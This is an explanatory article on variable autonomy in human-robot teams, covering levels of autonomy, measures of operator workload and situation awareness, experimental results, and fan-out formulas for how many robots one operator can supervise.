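# Why human-robot teams use variable autonomy: operator workload, fatigue, situation awareness and human adaptability

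## What is variable autonomy, and why do researchers propose it?

Variable autonomy means that a robot's level of autonomy changes while it works, so that control passes back and forth between a person and the robot. For example, an operator outside a partly collapsed building might steer a small search robot with a joystick while watching video from its camera. When the leader of the rescue team asks what the operator has found, the operator stops driving for a minute to answer. Under plain remote control, the robot would stand idle until the conversation ended, but variable autonomy lets the operator click on a spot on the map and talk to the team leader while the robot drives there by itself, avoiding obstacles.

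A robot may have to carry on without its operator for a while if communication fails, since rubble and thick concrete weaken the radio signal and a cable can tangle. Control can also pass from the robot to the operator. If the navigation software gets the robot stuck in a corner, the operator can free it with the joystick. *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "idle time" for all such stretches without progress towards the goal, whether the operator has neglected the robot or the software has failed. The paper starts from the hypothesis that handing control to the other party at these moments improves the performance of the whole system.

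Operators have long normally run robots in dangerous places by teleoperation, which is direct remote control of every movement. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) gives three reasons. Disaster sites are unstructured and keep changing, the work requires human judgement on incomplete information (for instance, about whether a victim is alive), and industries in which mistakes have serious consequences distrust autonomous systems. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, for example, workers teleoperated robots that had autonomous functions. But field studies repeatedly found that operators needed more help from their robots. Variable autonomy is meant to provide that help while keeping the operator involved.

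### Levels of autonomy

A level of autonomy is how much of the sensing, planning and acting a robot does itself. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, often use "level of automation" to mean much the same thing. The idea goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching depths at which the work became too dangerous, and nobody could yet build a machine to do it alone. Sheridan and Verplank thought it sensible to add some computer help to a vehicle that a person still directed.

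They set out ten levels. At the lowest, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out once the person approves. At the top, the computer decides and acts without needing approval. Teleoperation is near the bottom. Supervisory control is higher, because the vehicle runs by itself for a period and a distant operator steps in occasionally.

The same report distinguished between sharing and trading control, and researchers still use this distinction. A person and a computer share control when both are active at once, as when the operator steers and the software brakes before a wall. They trade control when they take turns. Sharing allows the computer to make the person's work easier or to extend what the person can do. Trading allows it to stand by as a backup or to replace the person altogether. Researchers therefore already hoped to lighten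 the operator's work when they first proposed the levels.

A single scale of automation levels does not show which part of a job the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

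The simulated robot in the 2016 experiment by Chiou and colleagues shows why the split is useful. It had two levels, called teleoperation and autonomy. At both levels, a laser scanner supplied a map, so the robot gathered much of the information, and a person chose where it should go. The levels differed in who planned the path and did the driving. "Autonomy" in this literature often means something as limited as planning a path and driving to a destination that a person has chosen.

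These frameworks mostly assume that a designer picks a level and the machine stays there. Variable autonomy drops the assumption. (Some critics reject the ladder itself, on the ground that more autonomy need not mean less human control.)

### Who may change the level

When a robot has more than one level of autonomy, someone or something has to decide when to switch between them. Researchers distinguish three arrangements by who or what makes this decision.

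Under human-initiative control, only the operator may change the level of autonomy. In the 2016 experiment, the operator changed the level by pressing a joystick button once. The robot may still offer advice. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, a review of the field by Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), describes a robot that requests a switch when its predicted chance of reaching the goal falls. The review classes this design as human-initiative because the operator can refuse.

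Under robot-initiative control, which Reinmund and colleagues call "system initiative", only the machine may change the level of autonomy. One design in their review moves from manual to autonomous control as the number of vehicles under one operator rises. Another uses a learning algorithm to predict whether the person or the robot will do each task more efficiently, and assigns the task accordingly. The rescue robot with the dead radio link needs something of this kind, because its operator cannot send it a command to change levels. If the machine hands control back, somebody must still be present, paying attention and willing to take it.

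In mixed-initiative control, both the operator and the robot have the authority to change the level of autonomy. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin take their definition from the roboticists Jiang and Arkin, who count initiative as mixed only if every member of the team has the authority to step in and take control. Software that brakes to prevent a collision acts on its own initiative, but it does not meet this definition because it leaves the level of autonomy unchanged.

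Human-factors researchers have their own terms for similar ideas. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a thesis from North Carolina State University, calls the power to change the automation "invocation authority". The operator, the computer or both can hold it. When both hold it, each suggests changes and approves the other's.

### One idea, many names

After 1978, the idea of a machine with several levels of autonomy spread slowly. It took hold in robotics in the late 1990s, and an early definition came from a 1999 symposium on "agents with adjustable autonomy", which described it as adjusting an agent's level of autonomy dynamically, depending on the situation. Early applications included space missions and urban search and rescue. Researchers then introduced many different labels, which can confuse readers of the original papers.

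Some researchers choose the label according to who changes the level of autonomy. They call autonomy "adjustable" or "adaptable" when the operator changes it and "adaptive" when the machine does. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2024) also uses "adjustable" for changes by the operator, but uses "sliding" for changes by the machine. Others treat adjustable, adaptive and sliding autonomy as synonyms, and *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) does the same with "variable" and "adjustable". The label alone therefore tells the reader very little about how a system works, and it is safer to check whether the operator or the machine can change the level of autonomy.

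Researchers also disagree about the scope of the term. Theodorou, Chiou and colleagues (2024), in *Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming*, use variable autonomy as an umbrella term that includes shared control. Reinmund and colleagues regard shared control as one particular level of autonomy, so a robot that always blends its own steering with the operator's has fixed autonomy. The narrower usage is more helpful for judging the reasons behind variable autonomy because it isolates the change of level during the work, which is the feature that is supposed to matter.

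### What 42 papers mean by it

The review by Reinmund and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to find out what researchers mean by variable autonomy and why they want it. In January 2022, Reinmund's team searched four databases for work published from 2010 to 2021, then followed up references and citations, which gave them 732 papers. They narrowed these to 42 by removing duplicates, screening titles and abstracts, favouring papers that were often cited or came from prominent venues, and reading the remaining 67 in full. Search and rescue was the most common application, with 13 papers, followed by military uses with nine.

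This procedure favors influential work, and the reviewers say they did not aim for a complete survey. They also left out research that did not deal with the design or implementation of such systems. The review therefore gives a good picture of what leading engineers in the field believe, but it is a poorer guide to what operators would say they need.

Of the 42 papers, 30 defined their central term, using six different terms for the concept. Reinmund and colleagues drew on these definitions to write their own, which describes variable autonomy as a strategy for human-robot interaction in which the robot becomes more or less autonomous during the work as the context changes. This excludes robots whose level of autonomy is set only once, before the job, and changes made for no reason. The change in context may be in the task, the operator's condition, the robot's performance or the surroundings,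 and either the person or the robot may respond to it.

On motives the papers agreed far more than on words. Almost all the reasons come down to a balancing of strengths, with the robot covering for the weaknesses of the person and the person for those of the robot. Stated separately, they make five claims:

1. Robot autonomy reduces the operator's workload. While the robot steers, the operator has attention to spare for the radio, the map or a second robot.
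2. Robot autonomy reduces stress and fatigue. Contreras and colleagues heard from operators in Japan, who were preparing for work at Fukushima Daiichi, that repetitive tasks and communication delays demanded constant alertness and concentration. Automating the simple, repetitive parts ought to help.
3. Robot autonomy compensates when the operator loses track of the robot's surroundings. A camera gives a narrow view and little sense of depth, while the robot's own sensors can go on measuring the distance to the wall.
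4. People can cope with complex and uncertain environments that defeat the robot.
5. A team that combines these abilities is more effective, more efficient and safer.

These are the kind of motives authors give in an introduction, and agreement among authors is not evidence that they are right. The reviewers cite only four papers for the benefits to the operator (less workload, stress and fatigue, and help with lost situation awareness) and only seven for human adaptability. They add that most of the experiments took place in simulations or purpose-built arenas.

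The claims about workload, fatigue and situation awareness concern autonomy in general. If they are true, a robot that always stayed at its highest level of autonomy would provide those benefits in full. Human adaptability is the reason to use lower levels at times. Only the claim about team performance depends on switching between levels, and it can be false even if the other claims are true, if switching harms performance more than it helps.

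Two of the 42 papers describe the aim as fitting the automation to the operator's needs, rather than balancing the strengths of humans and robots. Methnani and colleagues, who approach the subject from AI ethics, want people to keep meaningful control of the decisions that matter without being overwhelmed by operational detail. This is partly an argument about workload, but they value human control for accountability, while the engineers mostly value it for improving performance.

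### Workload and situation awareness

Testing any of these claims means measuring what goes on in the operator, and two concepts do most of the work.

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person relative to the mental and physical capacity that person has available. The same drive through the same maze can thus be a heavy load for a beginner and a light one for an expert. The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that nine of the 42 reviewed papers used. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. The finished questionnaire has six scales:

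- mental demand: how much thinking, deciding and searching the task required;
- physical demand: how much bodily exertion;
- temporal demand: how rushed the person felt;
- performance: how well the person thinks the task went, with a poor result counting as higher load;
- effort: how hard the person had to work to get that result;
- frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged the person felt.

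After a trial, the participant rates each scale from low to high in twenty steps. In the full procedure, the participant also picks which scale contributed more to the load in each of the 15 possible pairs. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its weight, divided by 15. According to NASA's manual for the index, these scores vary less between raters than ratings on a single scale do, and the separate scales help show where the load comes from. Many later researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings.

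A questionnaire records what people feel and remember, so experimenters often add a secondary task, an extra job on top of driving the robot. In the 2016 experiment, Chiou and colleagues showed operators ten cards, each with two three-dimensional objects. On half of the cards the objects were the same but one was rotated by 150 degrees, and on the other half they were mirror images. Operators had to say aloud whether the two matched while still directing the robot. Experimenters can use such a task to increase the operator's workload, as they did here, or to measure it. If people get more cards right while the robot drives itself, driving was using capacity that is now free.

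Situation awareness is knowing what is going on around the robot well enough to act on it. The standard account, by the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels. The operator first perceives what matters (the video image is tilting), then understands what it means (one track has climbed onto rubble), and then anticipates what will happen next (the robot will tip over if it continues). Researchers were interested in how automation affects situation awareness well before variable autonomy became a field in robotics. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a paper in the journal *Ergonomics*, tested a range of automation levels in light of a proposal that intermediate levels would keep operators involved and therefore aware.

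Reinmund and colleagues report that robot autonomy compensates for lost situation awareness, by which they mean the ability to sense and perceive the robot's environment. This covers only perception, the first of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. A working laser scanner can detect a wall that the operator failed to see, but the operator may still not understand what the robot is doing about the wall or be able to predict where it will get stuck.

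## How much does robot autonomy reduce the operator's workload?

In most experiments, operators rate their workload lower when the robot does part of the job than when they control it directly, usually by a fifth to a half. A few experiments found no reduction, or even an increase. The results vary because autonomy removes one kind of work and adds another, and because workload is hard to measure.

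### Why teleoperation is demanding

Steering a wheeled robot involves little more than controlling its speed and direction, but the operator has to do it continuously. Robot arms are harder, because the operator may have to coordinate seven joints to produce one smooth reach. In *Model-Augmented Haptic Telemanipulation*, an overview of research at the German Aerospace Center, Hulin, Panzirsch and colleagues (2021) attribute the tedium of commanding robots partly to the number of separate movements to coordinate and partly to delay. When the picture comes back late, operators cannot correct a movement while making it, so they move the robot a little, wait to see the result, and then move it again.

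Delays of less than a second can raise an operator's workload. *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, a 2026 study of remote surgery, measured workload while operators moved pegs with a robot. At a delay of 900 milliseconds, the workload score reached 60, the highest value on the scale. Software that predicted the robot's movements lowered the score by 27.2%, to less than it had been at 600 milliseconds without the software.

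Some of the workload is physical or social. *Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment* (Odoh, Landowska and colleagues, 2024) describes how operators in the nuclear industry guide a pair of remote arms by moving an identical pair in the control room. The control arms have a wide range of motion, which forces people into awkward postures. Fixed cameras don't show all of the work, so operators sometimes have to move an arm they can't see properly. They also have to talk to colleagues while they work.

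Training does not remove these problems. In *Still Not Solved*, a review of teleoperation interfaces, Rea and Seo (2022) point out that one robot in search and rescue or similar work may need several specialised operators, who still struggle to avoid collisions.

### Why some tasks interfere more than others

Two tasks can each be easy and still be hard to do together. The psychologist Christopher Wickens explains this with multiple resource theory. In this theory, people have several partly separate pools of mental capacity, and tasks interfere to the extent that they draw on the same pool. *Managing workload in human–robot interaction* (Prewett, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) uses the theory to organise a review of experiments on robot operators.

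The theory divides mental capacity by stage of work, by sense, and by type of material. Perceiving and thinking share one pool, while responding has its own, so an operator can confirm an order aloud without losing track of the video. Two visual tasks interfere with each other more than a visual task and an auditory one do, though within vision, reading fine detail is partly separate from sensing movement and orientation. Spatial and verbal material also use different pools. Answering text messages can get in the way of talking to the team because both use the verbal pool.

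Teleoperation is mostly visual, spatial and manual, so studying a map should disturb an operator's driving more than listening to the team leader does. The card task with rotated objects, from the 2016 experiment by Chiou and colleagues, is close to the worst case because it also required vision and spatial reasoning. Only the hands were spared, since operators answered aloud.

The theory also implies that automation should mainly reduce the load of responding, because it takes over actions, while better displays should reduce the load of perceiving. In a 2026 experiment, *An audiovisual assistance system for beam-stopper positioning in intraoperative electron radiotherapy*, participants positioned a radiation shield by remote control, with or without guidance from sounds and images. The guidance cut their average rating of mental demand from 6.2 to 3.65, although they still made every movement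 themselves. Robot autonomy is thus only one way to reduce an operator's workload, and it may not be the best one when the difficulty is seeing what is going on.

In one experiment that Prewett and colleagues review, drone operators responded to alerts either by voice or by hand. Their performance fell as the alerts became more frequent and, contrary to prediction, the form of response did not affect the decline.

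### What autonomy removes and what it adds

When a robot can drive to a chosen point by itself, the operator no longer has to continuously correct its course. According to Rea and Seo, operators can think less about joints and sensors and more about the job.

Autonomy replaces some of the operator's work with new tasks. Operators have to choose a goal, express it in a form the software accepts, and check that the robot is pursuing it sensibly. If the robot slows down, they have to judge whether it is stuck or just moving carefully. They may need to correct a command, cancel it, or help the software with a decision it cannot make, such as where to grip an object. When they return from another task, they have to work out what happened in the meantime. If the robot can act on its own initiative, they may not know whether their command caused a movement.

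Autonomy reduces the operator's workload by the steering it removes, minus the work of setting goals, monitoring and stepping in. The reduction depends heavily on how often the robot needs help. An operator is largely free if the robot needs only a new destination every ten minutes, but a robot that gets stuck every twenty seconds could easily take more attention than steering it by joystick.

Prewett and colleagues similarly conclude from the experiments that automation reduces workload when it is almost perfectly reliable and may increase it otherwise. False alarms are particularly harmful. In one experiment they review, participants whose diagnostic aid often raised false alarms became slower to respond to all of its alerts and went back to checking the raw data, a task the aid was meant to spare them.

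### The RoboLeader experiment

RoboLeader is a software agent that the US Army Research Laboratory developed to help one person manage a team of robots. Wright, Chen and colleagues tested it in a simulator with 30 people from the Orlando area (*The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, 2013). Each participant took a convoy of their own crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone through a city. They had to pause and restart the vehicles to keep them at set distances, and change the route when they learned of a threat or a blocked road. Throughout, they also watched camera views of their surroundings and clicked on any armed people or vehicles they saw.

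Each participant completed three missions, each with a different level of autonomy and designed to last 25 to 40 minutes. In the manual mission, participants did everything themselves. In the semi-autonomous mission, RoboLeader kept the vehicles correctly spaced. In the "fully autonomous" mission, it also proposed new routes, but participants still decided whether to accept or change them and had to search for armed people without its help.

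Average workload on the NASA-TLX fell from 69.1 in the manual mission to 55.2 in the semi-autonomous one and 47.5 in the fully autonomous one. All the differences were statistically significant. Participants found 54.6% of the targets in the manual mission and 65.3% once RoboLeader took over the spacing, which suggests that some of the reduction in workload freed capacity for the search. Search performance didn't improve further when RoboLeader also planned the routes in the fully autonomous mission. Participants found 63.5% of the targets in that mission, even though they rated it the least demanding.

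The benefit also depended on the person. Wright and colleagues tested how well participants could imagine themselves facing in a different direction, which is one aspect of spatial ability. The lower-scoring half found more targets with each increase in autonomy. The higher-scoring half did best at the intermediate level, but at the highest level they did only about as well as the others. Wright and colleagues suspect that the higher scorers paid less attention when they had too little to do. This is plausible, but each half had only 15 people, and a second test of spatial ability, which used drawings of rotated cubes, showed no such pattern.

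They also conclude that people with good attentional control, meaning the ability to choose what to attend to and what to ignore, benefited from more autonomy, while people with poor attentional control struggled at every level. The evidence for this is weak. Participants' NASA-TLX scores showed no such difference, and the conclusion rests largely on pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort. The pupils of people with good attentional control became smaller as autonomy increased, while those of the others stayed about the same, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.106).

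In one of two earlier experiments with the RoboLeader agent, participants reported a lower workload when it helped them, but in the other they reported no difference.

### How much evidence there was by 2010

The review by Prewett and colleagues lists 12 experiments that varied the level of autonomy. Most recorded errors or speed, and only three measured workload. The reviewers conclude that more automation reduces subjective workload, but they cite only one of these experiments, a 2000 study of remote robots by Kaber, Onal and Endsley. It found lower workload, but also poorer situation awareness for some parts of the system.

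Other experiments in the review provide indirect evidence. In one, by Chen and Joyner, participants operated a ground robot while also doing a gunner's job. They did the robot task better under manual control than when the robot was semi-autonomous, but their gunnery was worse. Steering the robot evidently used capacity that the gunnery needed. A robot that drives itself can therefore be worth having even if it drives worse than a person, if the operator's other job is important enough.

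The reviewers' main advice is to have the person think of or choose the action and the machine carry it out. This fits multiple resource theory, because it automates the response and leaves the thinking to the operator. They also warn that the samples were small, mostly male and often highly educated. They assessed the findings in words rather than pooling them statistically, so the review gives no estimate of the average reduction in workload.

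### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments measure workload more routinely and use more capable robots. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a robot arm and a vision-language-action model, an AI model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They chose tasks the model was bad at; on its own, it succeeded in only 8.3% of attempts. Fourteen people did the tasks with a gamepad, with and without the model's help. In simulation, they put cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup.

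With assistance, the arm's movement was a weighted average of two commands:

movement = α × (model's command) + (1 − α) × (operator's command)

The model's share of control, α, was 1 whenever the operator left the controls alone. Zhou and colleagues compared three rules for setting α when the operator intervened. Under "takeover", α fell to 0, giving the operator full control. Under equal blending, it was 0.5. The third rule set α = 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the operator's command and the model's. Under this rule, α stayed close to 1 when the operator pushed in the same direction as the model and dropped almost to 0 when the operator pushed the opposite way.

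| Control | Workload, real arm | Success, real arm | Workload, simulation | Success, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 53.8 | 34.5% | 49.0 | 44.0% |
| Takeover | 36.2 | 77.4% | 32.2 | 65.5% |
| Equal blending | 38.5 | 64.3% | 53.1 | 44.0% |
| Weighting by agreement | 41.2 | 67.2% | 31.1 | 75.0% |

All three rules reduced workload on the real arm, where operators were actively in control less than half the time. In simulation, equal blending did not reduce workload. Zhou and colleagues think this is because one of the tasks required a long movement in the opposite direction to the model's commands. The average of two opposed commands is close to zero, so operators had to work against the assistance. The other two rules let the operator's command prevail.

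In the table, workload was also generally lowest where success was highest. Two of the six NASA-TLX scales cover perceived performance and frustration, so people may have reported a lighter load partly because the task went well. Participants also had only three minutes to get used to each new environment, and with more practice at teleoperation they might have gained less from the help.

Other experiments gave the robot a larger share of the job. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), ten people drilled with a two-armed construction robot. Their workload averaged 61.7 out of 100 under teleoperation and was 46.7% lower when the robot was semi-autonomous, with improvements on all six scales. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people herded a swarm of robots through a helper robot. Their workload on a 21-point scale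 averaged 11.87 when they steered the helper directly and 9.66 when they could give it ready-made movement commands. The reduction may have been modest because they still had to watch the swarm's shape and decide when to change commands, and because both versions had the same time limit.

A language-model assistant can replace a second operator. *Large language model-driven natural language interaction control framework for single-operator bimanual teleoperation* (2025) compared three ways to control a pair of robot arms. One operator with the assistant reported less workload on every NASA-TLX scale than a two-person team did. One operator who controlled both arms without help reported more workload than the team.

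Some studies have found higher reported workload with autonomy. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) divided 30 people into three groups, who all controlled two robot arms by moving a matching pair. One group had no assistance. In the other two, the computer sometimes moved one arm along a planned path while the operator controlled the other. On the first task, the unassisted group rated mental demand at 4.30 on average, and the assisted groups rated it at 5.90 and 6.20. Steering one arm while watching another that moves by itself may be harder than steering both. The groups may also have differed to begin with, since each person tried only one arrangement.

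*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) tested shared autonomy with users who operated a mobile robot at home through signals from their muscles. Practice alone made them much faster at teleoperation. By the last day they were faster still with shared autonomy, especially when the robot had to travel between rooms, but their workload was about the same with or without it.

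How much autonomy reduces workload also depends on how the person and the computer share control. *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (2026) tested three kinds of shared control for handling very small objects, and all three reduced workload compared with manual control. Workload scores were 44.4% lower when the computer's share was continually adjusted than when it was fixed. However, *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), a study of people driving a telepresence robot, tested the hypothesis that shared control is less demanding than taking turns and found similar outcomes for both.

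These percentages are only a rough guide. A NASA-TLX score of 30 does not mean half as much work as a score of 60, and the studies differ in their tasks and in how bad the manual alternative was.

### How far the measures can be trusted

Almost all of these reductions in workload were measured with questionnaires. Operators complete them after the task, and they can often guess which condition the researchers hope will do better. Objective measures would help check these ratings, and a robot might also use them to detect when its operator is overloaded and decide when to help. Odoh and colleagues tried to find out which measures work.

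The 35 participants moved a robot arm by guiding an identical one, as nuclear operators do. They had 60 seconds to pass a ring back and forth along a wire without touching it. At the same time, they listened to a series of digits and said whether each one matched the digit one, two or three places earlier. The more places they had to remember, the harder the task. In the easiest version, they answered "yes" every time. They also did the listening task without the robot. After each trial, they rated their mental, physical and overall workload from 1 to 5. Sensors recorded their skin conductance, pulse, and blood oxygen at the front of the brain.

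Participants' ratings of mental workload closely followed the difficulty of the listening task, differing significantly between all four versions, with or without the robot. The robot's average speed dropped from 3.6 centimetres per second in the easiest version to 3.0 in the hardest, and the arm used less power and energy, but these measures followed difficulty less closely and did not differ significantly between neighbouring levels. The number of times the ring touched the wire did not change. People had apparently protected their accuracy by slowing down, so a supervisor who counted only mistakes would not have noticed the strain.

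The body signals were the worst measures of workload. Skin conductance and pulse rate rose slightly when people used the robot, but did not respond to the difficulty of the listening task. The brain sensor could distinguish some levels of difficulty when participants were not doing the robot task, but it lost this ability during teleoperation, when a robot would need the measurement.

Odoh and colleagues conclude that performance is the most robust guide to workload during teleoperation. Performance did indicate workload better than body signals, but by less than their paper's title suggests. Power and energy both depend on how fast the arm moves, so three of the successful measures largely reflect the same slowing down by participants. The statistical tests also treated each trial as independent, although every participant contributed many, which makes a small change in one person's pulse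 hard to detect among the large differences between people. Asking participants distinguished levels of difficulty better than either performance or body signals.

The experiment also tests multiple resource theory, which predicts that listening to digits and answering aloud should interfere little with a visual, manual task because the two draw on separate pools of capacity. Participants made more mistakes with the digits when they were moving the arm, and moved the arm more slowly when the digits were difficult, so separate pools reduce interference without eliminating it.

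Measures of workload can disagree because each one captures something different. A questionnaire captures the frustration of doing badly, and its total score can hide changes that cancel out. In *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces for Primitive Manipulation* (2026), overall workload for a pushing task was about the same with two controllers, although some individual scales were higher with one controller and some with the other.

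Performance depends on how people respond to workload as well as on the workload itself. When a task gets harder, some people try harder and get the same results, while others slow down or stop. In *Understanding Whole-Body Robot Teleoperation Strategies Under Diverse Task Objectives and Constraints* (2026), participants rated one of four tasks as more mentally demanding than the rest, and they also spent a larger share of that task giving the robot no commands. Body signals also change for reasons other than mental workload, such as physical effort and emotion, and pupils respond to light.

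A secondary task measures only the kind of spare capacity that it uses. If autonomy reduces how much an operator has to watch, performance on a listening task may improve little, even though the operator could now watch a second screen. The target search in the RoboLeader experiment was a good choice of secondary task because it was visual and was a job the participants would have had to do in a real convoy.

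In that experiment, the questionnaire, the target search and several eye measures all indicate that the manual mission was the most demanding. Only the questionnaire scores and pupil size differed between the two levels with RoboLeader's help. People's eyes came to rest on something about as often at both levels, and their blink rate was nearly the same. Wright and colleagues suggest that participants may have rated the highest level as less demanding because they were less engaged, or even bored. The first step away from manual control therefore freed attention that people used, but the evidence that the second step freed any more is much weaker.

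## How many robots can one person look after?

When a robot drives itself, its operator can rest, do another job or look after a second robot. Employers have good reasons to prefer the second robot, including limited staff, the cost of labour and the danger to people who work near the robots (Wong and Seet, 2017, *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*). After the attacks of September 2001, for example, fire chiefs at the World Trade Center wanted as few people as possible in the rubble.

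In practice, one robot has often needed more than one person. The MQ-9 Reaper, a military drone, needs a pilot and a second person to operate its payload. *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012), a report for Canada's defence department, found that most uncrewed military vehicles needed several people each.

The goal of saving staff also conflicts with the goal of reducing the operator's workload. Workload has tended to rise with the number of robots wherever researchers have varied it. In one experiment that Wong and Seet review, people inspected an area with two, four or eight robots, and their workload was significantly higher with eight. If employers respond to more capable robots by giving each operator more of them, operators may end up as busy as before.

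### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

One operator can serve several robots only if each can be left alone for a while. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, describe this with two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must then attend to the robot to bring its performance back up, including the time spent finding out what it is doing, deciding what it should do next and giving the command.

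Suppose the operator has just finished with one robot. That robot will work acceptably for NT seconds, and in that time the operator can attend to NT/IT other robots, one after another. Adding the first robot gives the fan-out, which is the estimated number of robots that one operator can handle at once:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If neglect time is 60 seconds and interaction time is 15 seconds, the operator has time for four other robots before the first needs attention again, so the fan-out is 5. Under teleoperation, neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is close to 1.

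An operator who works at the full fan-out has no time left for anything else. In the example, each robot takes 15 seconds out of every 75, or 20% of the operator's time, so five robots take all of it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the operator in the example could look after three robots, since a fourth would keep them busy 80% of the time.

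Fan-out also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. An operator who tolerates slower progress from each robot can leave it alone for longer and so manage more robots.

### Robots that wait for help

The basic formula assumes that a robot gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell add two kinds of waiting. A robot may have to queue while the operator deals with another one, or it may wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and does not realise that it needs help. Their formula is:

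fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Here WT is the time a robot waits in queues plus the time it waits because the operator has lost situation awareness. WT excludes the time the robot stands by while the operator thinks about its problem, because IT already includes that time. If each robot in the example waits 15 seconds before the operator notices it, the estimate falls from 5 to 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3.

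The formula counts waiting time as time the operator spent on the robot. This is reasonable when the operator is idle and unaware of the problem. It is harder to justify when robots are queuing for attention, because the operator is then working on another robot, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit, not a forecast of the exact number.

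The experiment had 12 participants, most of whom had military or piloting experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, in two 30-minute sessions with either seven or 13 events that required a change of plan. Three people used each of four scheduling displays. The simplest was a table, and the second was a timeline. The third was a timeline that also highlighted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. The fourth, the most automated, armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

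Waits caused by lost situation awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits caused by queues. Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The estimate fell by 36% even with the most automated display, which should have left little to queue for. People whose display suggested changes became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. But only three people used each display, so the comparison between displays is weak, and the overall difference in unnoticed waiting was not statistically significant.

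More autonomy can lengthen the time a robot waits for help. In the first of four experiments in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. They either steered it or gave it waypoints, a series of points to drive to in order. When the robot got stuck, people took significantly longer to notice and deal with it if it had been following waypoints, presumably because they had become engaged in the arithmetic. An alarm and a flashing icon removed the difference.

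Slowness in noticing problems can cancel the fan-out gained from higher autonomy. If a higher level of autonomy doubles neglect time (NT) from 60 to 120 seconds, but the operator now takes 15 seconds to notice a problem in addition to the 15 seconds of interaction, the estimated fan-out is 120/(15 + 15) + 1 = 5 robots, the same as before.

### Why a team might need variable autonomy

Crandall and colleagues measured how the level of autonomy affects neglect time. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes, each using two of three control methods. The methods were steering with a joystick while the robot avoided obstacles, telling the robot what to do at the next junction, and setting a series of waypoints. After each interaction, the software locked the students out of that robot for 5 to 60 seconds and gave them a second robot to guide or arithmetic to do.

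After 30 seconds without attention, a robot with waypoints was still making progress at about 40% of its capacity. Robots under the other two methods had stopped or nearly stopped making progress. The operator had to attend to a joystick-controlled robot almost constantly to keep it at an average of even 30% of capacity.

A harder environment shortens neglect time, because a robot among clutter and many junctions is more likely to go wrong. If NT in the example falls from 60 to 30 seconds, the fan-out drops from 5 to 3. An operator with five robots must then abandon two, accept worse performance, or raise the level of autonomy, if a higher level works in that environment.

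Keeping every robot at its highest level of autonomy can also reduce performance. Eight students guided a real robot through a condemned building with boxes placed as obstacles, while playing Tetris as a secondary task. The robot reached a higher level of performance when they directed it from junction to junction than when they set waypoints, which it sometimes misplaced because it did not always know exactly where it was. But its performance also declined faster without attention under junction-to-junction control. An operator with time to spare would therefore do better with this lower level of autonomy, while one with several robots might need to use waypoints. The best level changes during a mission as the environment and the demands on the operator change.

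### When the assumptions fail

The formula applies to similar robots with independent tasks, and to an operator who can switch attention between them at no cost.

For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Suppose one robot can be left for 20 seconds and two others need 15 seconds of attention each. The team fails the test, however long those two can wait, because attending to both takes 30 seconds. Raising the first robot's level of autonomy until its neglect time reaches 30 seconds would solve the problem without changing the other two. The test is slightly too strict because it assumes the operator visits each robot once per round. In this example, the operator could return to the first robot after attending to only one of the others.

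They used this approach to predict how well teams of three simulated robots would perform. Data from 13 people provided the neglect and interaction times for two control methods: directing a robot from junction to junction, and choosing a region for the robot to reach by itself. Another 24 people then managed teams with each combination of the two methods and collected nine goals per session. The predictions ranked the combinations almost correctly. But in the more complex mazes, people with two or three junction-directed robots finished much faster than predicted.

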